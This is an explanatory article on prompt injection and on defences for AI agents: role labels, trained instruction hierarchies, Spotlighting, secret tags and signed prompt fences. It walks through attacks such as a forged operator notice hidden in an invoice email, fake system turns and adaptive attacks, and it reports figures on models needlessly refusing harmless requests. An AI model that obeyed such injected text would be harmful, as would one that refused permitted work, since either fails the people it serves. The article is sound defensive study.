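# Trusted metadata and forgery-resistant channels between the components of AI systems

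## How messages reach an AI agent and how their source can be faked

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks, such as answering email, editing code or paying bills. The model reads text from many parties. The business that built the application (the operator) writes standing instructions, and the person using it types requests. The agent's tools return web pages, files, emails and database records, which strangers may have written. In larger systems, other agents also send messages. All of this reaches the model as text, so one author's words can pass for another's.

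Trusted metadata is information about a message, such as its sender, time or permissions, that the message's content cannot set or change. A postmark works roughly this way, because the person who writes the letter does not apply it. Engineers have tried five broad ways of giving agents something similar: training models to respect source labels, marking the source in the text or inside the model, authenticating messages in software, keeping untrusted text away from decisions, and limiting what a deceived agent can do.

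### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation, turned into numbers) and predicts what comes next. Chat models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the application supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A template then turns the list into one sequence, usually adding special control tokens, called role labels here, to show where each message begins and whose it is.

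OpenAI documents the message format of its gpt-oss models in enough detail to follow one exchange from start to finish. The system message comes first and gives the model's identity, the date and the amount of reasoning wanted. The developer message then gives the operator's instructions (here, to use a friendly tone) and describes the functions the model may call. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco follows, then the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function, and the function's reply that it is sunny and 20 degrees. Software joins these messages end to end and adds the opening of a new assistant message, which the model continues. Each message consists of an opening marker, a header with the role, a marker that starts the content, the content itself, and a closing marker. In the weather reply, the header contains the function's name.

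Models learn these conventions in training, and different models learn different ones. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers for the same conversation. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The boundary between speakers is a pattern the model learned, and nothing in its architecture enforces it.

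The software around the model controls the role labels. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, states that the application, never the model, sets the role. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), a security company's account of how role labels work, describes how software protects the markers for these labels. The software first converts the text of each message into ordinary tokens and then inserts the reserved control tokens, so a marker that somebody types into an email comes out as ordinary characters. Yeung adds that such look-alikes can still sway a model.

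A role label shows which slot the software put a text into, not necessarily who wrote it. OpenAI defines the user role as covering what end users type and as a catch-all for other data, and developers may submit "assistant" messages that no model generated. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a postscript telling the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The user sent the whole message but almost certainly did not write the postscript, and a single label on the message cannot show that. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the summary and ask the user about the postscript's instructions.

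Memory makes the origin of text even harder to trace. An agent saves notes from one session, and its software adds them to the model's input in a later one. If a note includes a sentence copied from a web page, the sentence may return with no sign of where it came from. Agents also pass text to each other. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that an orchestrator (an agent that divides up a task) acts as an operator or user for its subagents (the agents that receive the parts). The orchestrator should treat anything the subagents send back as information, not as instructions it has to follow. This rule is sensible because a subagent that has read a hostile web page may repeat what was on it.

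### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make it follow instructions that the text's author has no authority to give. In an early example, Riley Goodside told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text from English into French. The text was itself an instruction to ignore those directions and produce a taunt, and GPT-3 produced the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them, but the result was the same. In September 2022, a day after the first examples appeared, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and attributed the problem to people building products by joining a prewritten prompt to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot built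 this way, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

In these cases the attacker was the person typing, which makes the injection direct. An indirect injection arrives in content that the model reads for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) was the first published study of indirect injection, with demonstrations against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and the researchers' own applications. Without access to the victim's chat window, an attacker can plant instructions on a web page and push the page up the search rankings, hide them in a public code repository, or email them to an assistant that reads the inbox. When a user opened a page beside the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's browser, instructions on that page steered the model even if the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues also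 worked out how an injection might last and spread. If the assistant copies it into memory, it comes back in later sessions, and if the assistant can send email, the injection can make it send copies to other people.

In a 2025 account of its own defences, Microsoft stresses that a plain text file, or any tool result an outsider can influence, is enough for a prompt injection attack. If the attack works, the agent acts with the user's credentials. By 2025, injection was among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that injection is better understood as the first step of a longer attack, in which the intruder goes on to gain privileges and move to other systems.

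### Telephone tones and databases

Other systems have carried commands and data on the same channel, with similar results. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the American telephone network of the 1960s, where playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone gave the caller free calls. A plastic whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complex or try to keep them secret, but the switch still accepted commands from the line that carried the voices. In the 1980s, Signaling System 7 fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the switch by playing tones. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, starts from the same example and treats language models as the latest case of a very old problem.

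The first comparison security engineers make is with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting a visitor's username between two quotation marks. An attacker can enter a username that starts with a closing quotation mark and continues with a command to delete the table of users, and the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank where the username belongs and supplies the username separately, so the database never reads it as part of the command.

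Willison first hoped for a similar fix that would put instructions in one parameter and data in another. One GPT-3 model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but it was still vulnerable to injection through the input. By April 2023 he had concluded that the fix was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the fullest account of where the comparison fails. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so a defence can enforce that distinction, but a language model simply predicts the next token from all of its input. Training a model to prefer instructions, or highlighting which part is data, imposes a distinction that the model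 itself does not make, and he doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem in the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection. His argument is about the model and does not rule out keeping commands and data apart in the software around it. He recommends safeguards of that kind, which limit the system's actions without relying on the model's judgment.

Another difference is that a username never needs to contain a database command, but people often want an agent to act on what it reads. In one Model Spec example, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security updates listed on the company's internal wiki. That request gives the page's instructions some authority, but an intruder has altered the page to call for switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. A filter that stripped every instruction from every document would stop this attack,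 but it would also prevent the assistant from fulfilling the request when nobody had tampered with the page. Schneier on Security makes the broader point that much of a language model's usefulness comes from the influence of data on its behaviour.

### The invoice and the forged notice

Suppose a firm uses an AI office assistant with access to email and payments. The operator's instructions allow it to pay invoices of up to €1,000 from known suppliers and require a clerk's approval for anything larger. The clerk asks it to deal with the new invoices, which include an emailed bill for €4,800. Under the bank details, an attacker has written a paragraph that looks like a message from the operator and says that payment limits have gone up to €10,000 and today's invoices need no approval. If the model mistakes this paragraph for a real operator notice, it will pay the bill without the clerk's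 approval.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails and one of them leads the agent to send the user's bank statements to a stranger.

The notice has no authority under OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a trained order of priority among roles, gives tool results no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Anthropic wants Claude to take note that an email contains instructions without obeying them, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Both companies are describing intended behaviour, and testing is needed to show how reliably their models behave that way.

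The threat model assumes that the attacker can write text the agent will read, but holds no secret keys and cannot change the host software, which is the program that assembles the token sequence, calls the model and runs its tools. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* explain that the attacker never logs in, because the user delivers the attacker's text to an agent that can act on it.

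With that one power, the attacker can send as many invoices as they like and reword the notice each time. They can imitate the operator's style, perhaps closely, because prompts leak; Willison's first post on the subject showed GPT-3 printing its own instructions. They can also write from a real address at a real company, so the email passes ordinary checks. The threat model excludes stolen keys, a hacked server, a dishonest operator and tampering with training data, which Schneier on Security counts as another form of injection.

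The attacker cannot change the role label. The host software fetched the email through a tool and correctly labelled it as a tool result, and that label stays correct whatever source the attacker claims for the paragraph. The forgery works only if the model acts on the claim despite the label.

### Who sent it, was it altered, and may they ask for it

Three questions about a message are easily confused: who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether the sender has the authority to make the request. Cryptographers treat the first two as separate goals, which IEEE's *Message authentication* calls data origin authentication and data integrity, and they distinguish both from secrecy. The third lies outside cryptography. The forged notice shows why it helps to ask them separately. The email arrived exactly as its author wrote it, so it passes an integrity check, and it may well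 have come from the address it shows. But its author has no authority to set the firm's payment limits, and a supplier the firm had used for twenty years wouldn't have it either.

A message authentication code, or MAC, lets a receiver check both where a message came from and whether it was altered. Sender and receiver share a secret key, *k*. The sender feeds the key and the message, *m*, into a published algorithm, which returns a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends the tag with the message. The receiver does the same calculation on the message that arrived and accepts it only if the two tags match. If someone changed €1,000 to €10,000 in transit, the tags would not match. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that nobody without the key can feasibly work out the tag for a new message, even after seeing the tags of many others, so collecting genuine operator notices does not help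 an attacker forge a new one.

Because both sides hold the same key, either could have made any given tag, so a MAC cannot settle a dispute between them about who did. An operator that sends notices to a thousand customers must also give each of them a key that can create notices as well as check them. With digital signatures, the operator instead signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make one.

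Neither method stops replay, in which an attacker resends an old, genuine message. Suppose the operator raised the limit to €10,000 for one day in June, in a properly signed notice, and somebody kept a copy. If they resend it in September, the signature will still be valid. The usual remedy is to put a serial number or an expiry time inside the signed text and have the receiver reject any message whose number it has already seen or whose expiry time has passed. Naming the intended recipient in the signed text prevents a related trick, in which an attacker sends one customer's notice to another customer.

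A valid tag or signature proves that someone with the key produced this exact text, but it doesn't establish what authority that sender has. The proof holds only until software places the text in the token sequence. After that, the model has at most another label to indicate the source.

That last gap was causing damage long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a computer timesharing company that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company but no way to specify which it was using for each file.

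The compiler in that story used its own permission on behalf of a user who did not have it, and security engineers now call any component that does this a confused deputy. Nobody forged anything, since the user was real and the file name reached the compiler unaltered. David C applies the term to language models. He argues that a programmer can repair a compiler, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that somebody will eventually confuse it and decide beforehand how much harm that can cause. In the invoice case, the assistant is the deputy. When it pays the €4,800, the bank receives a well-formed request from an account that is entitled to make payments, and nothing in the request shows that the reason for it came from a stranger's email.

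## Role labels that models are trained to obey

The attacker in the invoice case can write anything in the email but cannot change the label that the host software puts on it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on this for their main defence, which is to train their models to rank instructions by role label. A paragraph in a tool result then has only the authority of a tool result, however official it looks, so a forged instruction can fail without anyone detecting it.

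Models need some ranking of this kind even when every message is genuine. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model acting as a maths tutor. The operator has told it to help a student without giving away the answer, and the student asks for just the answer. Neither has forged anything, so authentication cannot settle whose request should prevail, but a trained order of priority does.

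### Reserved tokens and typed imitations

A marker typed into an email is harmless only if the host encodes each message's content as plain text before adding the reserved control tokens. If the host instead joins messages and markers into one string and tokenises the whole string with a setting that recognises markers anywhere, the typed marker becomes a real control token, and the sender can start a system message. SQL injection results from the same mistake, and the fix is equally complete here because a correctly encoded email cannot contain a control token.

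A tool result can still contain a good imitation of a role marker. An attacker can imitate the end of the tool result, then put an instruction in a fake system or user turn formatted like the model's chat template. *ChatInject* (2025) found that injections formatted as chat turns succeeded against agents much more often than plainly worded ones. Such an attack can succeed because the host encoded the marker wrongly, which its programmer can fix, or because the model treated a look-alike as the real marker, which correct encoding cannot prevent.

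### System messages sent partway through a conversation

System instructions normally come before the whole conversation. An operator who needs to add a rule partway through a long session could edit them, but Anthropic's servers can store the processing of earlier messages for reuse, and editing the opening means that work must be repeated. The operator could put the rule in a user message instead, but it would then have only a user's priority. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a third option, in which the host appends a message with the role "system" where the rule should start to apply, and Claude gives it an operator's priority. The feature works on versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, on Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

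Anthropic's software enforces rules on where such a message can go. It must directly follow either a user turn, which may deliver tool results, or an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. It must also be the last message or come directly before the model's reply. The server therefore returns an error if a host places one between a tool call and its result. These checks cover only the message's position, and the server cannot determine who wrote the text.

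Anthropic therefore warns developers never to put raw tool output, retrieved documents or web content in a system message, because Claude would give that text the operator's authority. Later system messages also take precedence over earlier ones and over the instructions at the top. Suppose the programmer of the office assistant wants it to notice new mail promptly and has the host copy each incoming email into a system message. The forged notice would then arrive with a genuine operator label and override the operator's real €1,000 limit for the rest of the session, without the attacker having to imitate any markers. A safer host would use the system message only to announce that mail has arrived and let the model fetch the email through a tool.

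Anthropic tells developers to keep third-party text in tool results and, in its guidance on prompt injection, to encode that text as JSON. JSON puts text between quotation marks and marks any quotation marks inside it as part of the text, so the content cannot end its own field. Software can then determine exactly where the text begins and ends, but the model still has to respect that boundary.

On most of the supported models, the host can also use a system message to pass on something the user types while Claude is busy with its tools. The message opens with a sentence attributing the text to the user, but its label attributes everything in it to the operator. If the user had pasted in part of a web page, that text would carry the operator's label too.

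Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 need different handling because Anthropic trained them to resist injection through tool results. When a system message comes straight after a tool result, they can mistake it for untrusted text and ignore it. For these two models, Anthropic advises adding the user's words to the user turn, after the last result. The ignored message has a genuine label, so the models evidently don't rely on the label alone and have also learned something about where hostile text tends to appear. Ignoring a real instruction is usually safer than obeying a forged one, but it could still be costly if the operator was trying to lower the payment limit.

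### Who may instruct the model

Role labels are useful only if the model has learned what each one entitles its author to do. OpenAI's Model Spec defines this in what it calls the chain of command. The newest version was released on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The levels, as OpenAI laid them out in 2025, apply to the invoice case as follows.

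| Level | Where its instructions come from | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone | Rules that no message can change |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | Any rules OpenAI sets for the product |
| Developer | The operator | The €1,000 limit |
| User | The person using the application | The clerk's request to deal with the invoices |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override | Avoiding swear words in the reply |
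| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text, images | The supplier's email and the forged notice |

The role names can confuse people who work with both companies, because system messages come from the operator in Anthropic's interface but from OpenAI in OpenAI's scheme, where the operator writes developer messages.

An OpenAI model deciding what to do should first collect possible instructions from the Model Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranking instruction, any that a later message of the same rank replaces, and any that look like mistakes. It should not treat text without authority as an instruction unless a higher-ranking instruction gives that text authority. The message format also allows blocks of untrusted text inside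 a message, so an operator can include a document in a user turn without giving it the user's authority. OpenAI adds that lower-ranking text must not influence how the model interprets higher-ranking rules, whether that text is a command to ignore previous instructions, a plea that thousands of people will die unless the model complies, or an argument that the rules actually require compliance.

In the invoice case, the model does not have to judge whether the operator really raised the limit, because an operator who wanted to raise it would have used a developer message.

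According to thezvi, the October 2026 version makes manipulation by third parties a separate category of risk and adds a rule that forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden part. It also moves the principle on controlling side effects from root level down to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. OpenAI cautioned that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported.

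Anthropic's constitution addresses forged claims of identity more directly. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic. If text in a user's turn purports to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust unless something verifies the claim. Claude can be less wary if following the text would make it more cautious. For example, if the operator allows swearing and a supposed operator message in the user's turn forbids it, Claude can stop swearing, since it would do that for a user. The forged notice would loosen a limit, so Claude should give it no benefit of the doubt. The notice is also in a tool result, so it doesn't start with even a user's trust.

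Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, whatever their role, even if they come in a real system message. It recommends that operators state what has changed ("the remaining budget is now Y") instead of telling Claude to disregard what the user said.

### Training before 2026

Early chat models learned to follow instructions from examples in which the instruction might be anywhere in the input, so their training did little to make them treat a sentence in a document differently from a sentence in a request. *StruQ* (February 2024) put the operator's instruction in one part of the input and the data in another, separated them with reserved delimiters, and removed any copies of the delimiters from the data. The researchers then trained a model on examples in which the data sometimes contained its own instruction and the correct answer followed only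 the operator's. The result resembles the parameterised query that Willison had hoped for, but the separation depends on the model's training and isn't guaranteed as it is in a database.

Two months later, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, with three ranks: system, user and tool. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a poem in Spanish of a certain length, among the roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For simplicity, they trained it to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results.

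*SecAlign*, from October 2024, kept StruQ's separation of instruction and data but trained the model on pairs of answers to inputs containing an injection. One answer followed the operator's instruction and the other followed the injected one, and training made the first more likely and the second less likely. This worked better than training only on good answers, at least against the attacks of the time. Attackers later got past both SecAlign and StruQ by adapting to them.

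### The rule in IH-Challenge

The most detailed public account of hierarchy training at a leading company is from March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, begin with a formal rule for combining instructions of different rank. Let *B*₀ be the set of all responses the model could give. Take the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool) and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that the *i*-th role's instructions allow. Then

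*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets;

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

Each role can narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow, but it cannot restore a response they have excluded. If a role's instructions would rule out every remaining response, the model ignores those instructions.

In the invoice case, the operator's message removes every response that pays more than €1,000 without approval. The clerk's request leaves responses that deal with the new invoices, and for the €4,800 bill that means asking for approval. The forged notice allows only responses that pay the bill at once. None of those remain, so the notice drops out. A different line in the same email might ask the firm to quote reference 4471 with its payment. Some of the remaining responses do that, so the model can follow the request. (It has to apply the rule to each instruction separately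 here. Treated as a single block, the email would lose its harmless request along with the forged one.)

The rule has a gap that the Model Spec does not. Suppose the email asks the assistant to send copies of this month's other invoices to an outside auditor. Neither the operator nor the clerk mentioned copies, so responses that send them are still in the set, and the formula lets the email's author choose one. Under the Model Spec, the assistant would reject the request because nobody gave the email authority to make it. Counting unstated wishes among the constraints would close the gap, since the operator would obviously object, but the model would then have to work out what those wishes are, and the formula doesn't specify how.

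### How the training works

Guo and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning. It produces several responses to the same input, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had found three ways this can go wrong. A model may fail a complicated task because the task is hard, and training on that score would not teach it about authority. A second language model used as the grader may score responses wrongly. The model being trained may also learn that refusing everything gets the highest score.

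The tasks are therefore very simple. A high-ranking message might require the word "kiwi" in the response, demand valid JSON, or forbid the model from revealing a PIN. A short Python program checks whether the response complied. The researchers had a language model write the tasks and the checking programs, tested each program on responses that should pass and others that should fail, and manually reviewed the ones that worked correctly. Each task also has an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, where the attack goes. Because only the lower-ranking message can be hostile, the program can check the response without analyzing the attack.

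A second model, with its safety training removed, fills the slot. It is given the high-ranking instruction and writes a message meant to make the model under training violate it. A tool inserts the message, runs the current version of the model under training, applies the Python check and reports whether the attack worked, sometimes with a sample response. The attacker revises its message and tries again until it stops or runs out of attempts. Its last message goes into the training example. The attacker does not learn between examples, but its attacks become harder to resist because the model it tests them on keeps improving.

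To discourage blanket refusal, some training tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden. For example, the high-ranking message might give a password and say that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to repeat the password. When the researchers left these tasks out of training, robustness across their tests rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

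### What the training achieved

The researchers applied this training to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness, the share of tests in which the response satisfies the highest-ranking instructions despite a conflict, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks. The gains were uneven. In OpenAI's own multi-turn conversations, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between system and user but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer.

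Guo and colleagues report a clear improvement against a set of attacks that they held back from training and that closely resembles the forged notice. These attacks insert a fake system message that gives the attacker authority. The result is encouraging for this approach because the model had to disregard a false claim of authority in wording it had not been trained on.

The evidence on injection through tools is thinner. In OpenAI's illustration, a user's agent looks up the next event on a calendar, and the tool's reply contains a planted instruction. The original model answers "ACCESS GRANTED", as the attacker wanted, while the retrained model reports the event. Retraining raised the score on an internal collection of such attacks from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00, but the collection is fixed, so this shows only that those particular attacks have stopped working. On CyberSecEval 2, a public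 benchmark that includes malicious instructions in tool output, retraining raised the score from 0.88 to 0.91.

Human attackers are harder to resist than a stored list of attacks. The company hired 127 remote workers across the United States and let them refine their attacks based on the model's responses. It offered a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of task type and system, to be split among those who succeeded. Robustness rose from 63.8% for the original model to 88.2% for the retrained one, even though the workers averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the retrained model. Using a second copy of the model to check each response for violations cut the attackers' success from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%. The workers attacked the same 19 types of task used in training, so this result is better evidence of resistance to new attacks than of robustness on unfamiliar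 tasks. About 4 attempts in 1,000 succeeded against the retrained model, which is not low enough to deter an attacker who can email unlimited invoices.

The training made GPT-5-Mini worse on two measures of ordinary use. Its answers to typical ChatGPT questions won 71% of comparisons with those of o1, an older OpenAI model, before the training and 66% after. A score for users' stylistic preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI reported both declines under the heading "No capability regressions", which is accurate for the science and mathematics tests in the same table but overstates the results on these two measures. The declines are small, and a company might reasonably accept them in an agent that handles payments but not in a writing assistant.

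### Why developers prefer trained labels

Businesses that build on a model can adopt this approach easily, because their software already sends messages with roles. They can switch to a better-trained model without changing anything else. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted more injections with the same system messages. Guo and colleagues also tried some common additions, such as repeating the operator's instructions after the untrusted text. Several made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. On the retrained model they helped little, and some made it both less robust and less capable. Operators who use such additions might therefore find that their next model works better without them.

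The training also carried over to situations it had not covered. The training tasks contained no violent or illegal requests, because a short program cannot judge those reliably. But when the researchers put a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Their explanation is that an unsafe request is another lower-ranking message that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. If that is right, a company can use simple, checkable exercises to train one skill that helps a model resist jailbreaks, system prompt leaks and injected instructions.

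Developers also value this approach because agents often need to follow instructions that arrive as data, such as a supplier's request to quote a payment reference. A model that had fully learned what StruQ teaches would follow none of them unless the user repeated them in the request. A ranked model can follow such an instruction when it fits what its operator and user want, and ignore the paragraph about the €10,000 limit two lines further down. But it has to make that distinction in every email without help from the label, which is the same for both lines.

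## Marking the source in the text or inside the model

A role label comes at the start of a message, and thousands of words may follow it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this signal is too weak. Only a few tokens carry information about the source, so the signal probably fades over a long input such as a novel, and an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. The researchers want to mark every token with its source, so that the forged notice would be labelled as outside text wherever it appeared in the email.

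Any operator can have the host software mark the source of a text by altering the text before the model reads it. A developer with access to the model's weights can instead alter the numbers that the model computes from the text. An attacker who can only write emails cannot produce this second kind of mark.

### Spotlighting

Microsoft researchers introduced a family of marks in the text called Spotlighting. As Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, the host changes the untrusted text and adds an instruction that explains the change and tells the model to obey nothing in that text. The three forms look like this when the untrusted text is "Pay this bill today":

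| Form | What the model receives | What the instruction explains |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< Pay this bill today >>` | The document lies between these symbols |
| Datamarking | `Pay^this^bill^today` | A special character separates the document's words |
| Encoding | `UGF5IHRoaXMgYmlsbCB0b2RheQ==` | The document is in base64, a standard way of writing data in letters and digits |

Hines and colleagues advise against fixed delimiters because a sender who knows the closing symbol can type it and continue outside the marked area. A random delimiter mostly prevents this, since the host generates a new string for each call to the model, after the attacker has written the email. If the string has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, a guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*ᵏ, which is about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. A leaked prompt also does little harm, because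 the host is unlikely to use that string again. Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences describes the delimiter as randomised.

Datamarking and encoding have loopholes too. If marks only replace spaces, an attack written without spaces would go unmarked, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting marks at random points between tokens. They also warn against simple ciphers such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. An attacker could send "Cnl guvf ovyy gbqnl", and the host's own encoding would turn it into "Pay this bill today". They prefer base64, which they call one-way. Anyone can decode base64, but it is harder to abuse because its output contains no spaces and the attacker would often have to send bytes that are not valid text.

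Their main test used three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) and 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and answer with a single keyword. An attack counted as a success only if the model abandoned its task, so a summary that mentioned the keyword did not count. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a written warning had almost no effect, while delimiters halved the attack success rate, which was about 60% without them. Datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1% in summarisation, but 8% of attacks still succeeded in question answering. With encoding, the rate was 0% in summarisation and 1.8% in question answering.

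Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, whereas GPT-4 still handled most tasks. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* also finds that base64 harms performance on some language tasks and proposes using several encodings together.

These rates are outdated, and they come from tests of old models against variations on one simple attack. Hines and colleagues also admitted that they did not clearly understand why Spotlighting helps. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a success rate above 95% for adaptive attacks on Spotlighting. Microsoft includes Spotlighting in its product Prompt Shields but describes it as probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but isn't guaranteed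 to stop it.

### Secret words, fresh tags and signed fences

Other researchers mark the text that the model should trust with a secret that outsiders do not have. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) does this with single words. An encoder rewrites the authorised user's request and replaces each sensitive command with a nonsense word, so that "delete this file" becomes "toeowx this file". The model turns "toeowx" into the real deletion command and the ordinary word "delete" into an invalid one. Emails do not go through the encoder, so an email asking for a deletion will contain the ordinary word unless its author has learned the secret one.

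Despite its name, this signature is a password. The model checks for a secret word, and an attacker only needs to find out what it is. Suo tested the method on GPT-4 using written instructions and on ChatGLM-6B, a small model, using fine-tuning. No attack succeeded on either, but the simulated attackers used ordinary commands and never tried to obtain the word. GPT-4 carried out every signed command, while ChatGLM-6B carried out only 73% of those in the multilingual group. The word also protects only the verb. If the clerk's request becomes "toeowx the new invoices", an attacker can leave "toeowx" in place and change the bank details.

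*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates new tags for every query. The host makes five tags with HMAC, a common way of building a message authentication code from a hash function. Two enclose the user's instruction and the external text. The model is meant to put the other three around its reasoning, its response to the user, and its response to any other instruction it finds. A parser then keeps only the response to the user, so the model may answer the forged notice as long as it tags that answer as unauthorised. In the invoice case, the parser would keep "ask the clerk for approval" and discard "pay €4,800 now".

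The tags are secret, the model sorts its responses, and software looks for the right tag in the output. The host derives the tags from changing state information, not from the text they enclose, so they work as fresh random strings and do not authenticate that text. In one published example, each tag has eight hexadecimal digits, giving about 4.3 billion possibilities. But the attacker does not have to guess the correct tag, because it is already in the model's input. The attacker only has to persuade the model to put the wrong response inside that tag.

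Wang and colleagues tried this. The attack never succeeded on GPT-3.5, but on Llama 3 8B it succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases, depending on the injected task. On a benchmark of simulated tool use, it failed on both models. They then removed parts of the defence from GPT-3.5. Without the secret tags, 6% to 18% of adaptive attacks succeeded, and without the policy telling the model to sort its responses, 34% to 56% did, so the sorting evidently mattered more than the secrecy. The defence also lowered answer quality, which a language model rated out of 10, from 8.31 to 6.73 on Llama 3 and from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues call this "a small decrease", which seems to understate it.

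*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses digital signatures. The host wraps each segment of the prompt in a tag that gives its type, trust rating, source and time, and signs the text and these details together. A software gateway checks every signature before the model receives the prompt, and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. An attacker would need the private key to forge a trusted segment, but could still write something persuasive in an untrusted one.

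Peh tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on scoring restaurant reviews, half of which contained an injection such as a fake system note demanding a rating of 100. Fences reduced the number of successful injections from 260 of 300 to zero. However, only the fenced prompts included explicit rules against following instructions in untrusted segments, so the comparison cannot show that the signatures contributed anything. Unsigned labels with the same rules might have worked equally well.

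Peh tried forging a fence only once, with a fake closing tag and a fake trusted segment, and the gateway rejected the prompt. Creating and checking the fences took about 2 milliseconds per request. Because the gateway rejects the whole prompt, a supplier could block the firm's invoice processing by typing a closing tag into an email, unless the host encodes the tag's characters first. Peh excludes denial of service from the threat model.

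Signed fences could help with the memory problem, in which the record of a text's origin is lost between sessions. Peh suggests signing documents when they enter the system and keeping their labels through storage and retrieval. The host would have to sign each piece again after splitting a document, and somebody would still have to decide what rating to give a summary written by the model.

### What is left for the model to check

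A common objection to all such schemes is that a language model cannot compute a cryptographic check. Verifying a message authentication code takes thousands of exact operations on bits, and one mistake changes the result. The model would also need the secret key in its input, where an injection might get it to print the key. In practice the model learns only to notice a tag, which gives no protection if the tag leaks or the model ignores it.

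The objection about leaks applies to Signed-Prompt, because Suo's defence depends on the word staying secret. FATH's results on Llama 3 show how a model can misuse a tag that has not leaked. Peh accepts the point about cryptography and does not require the model to do any.

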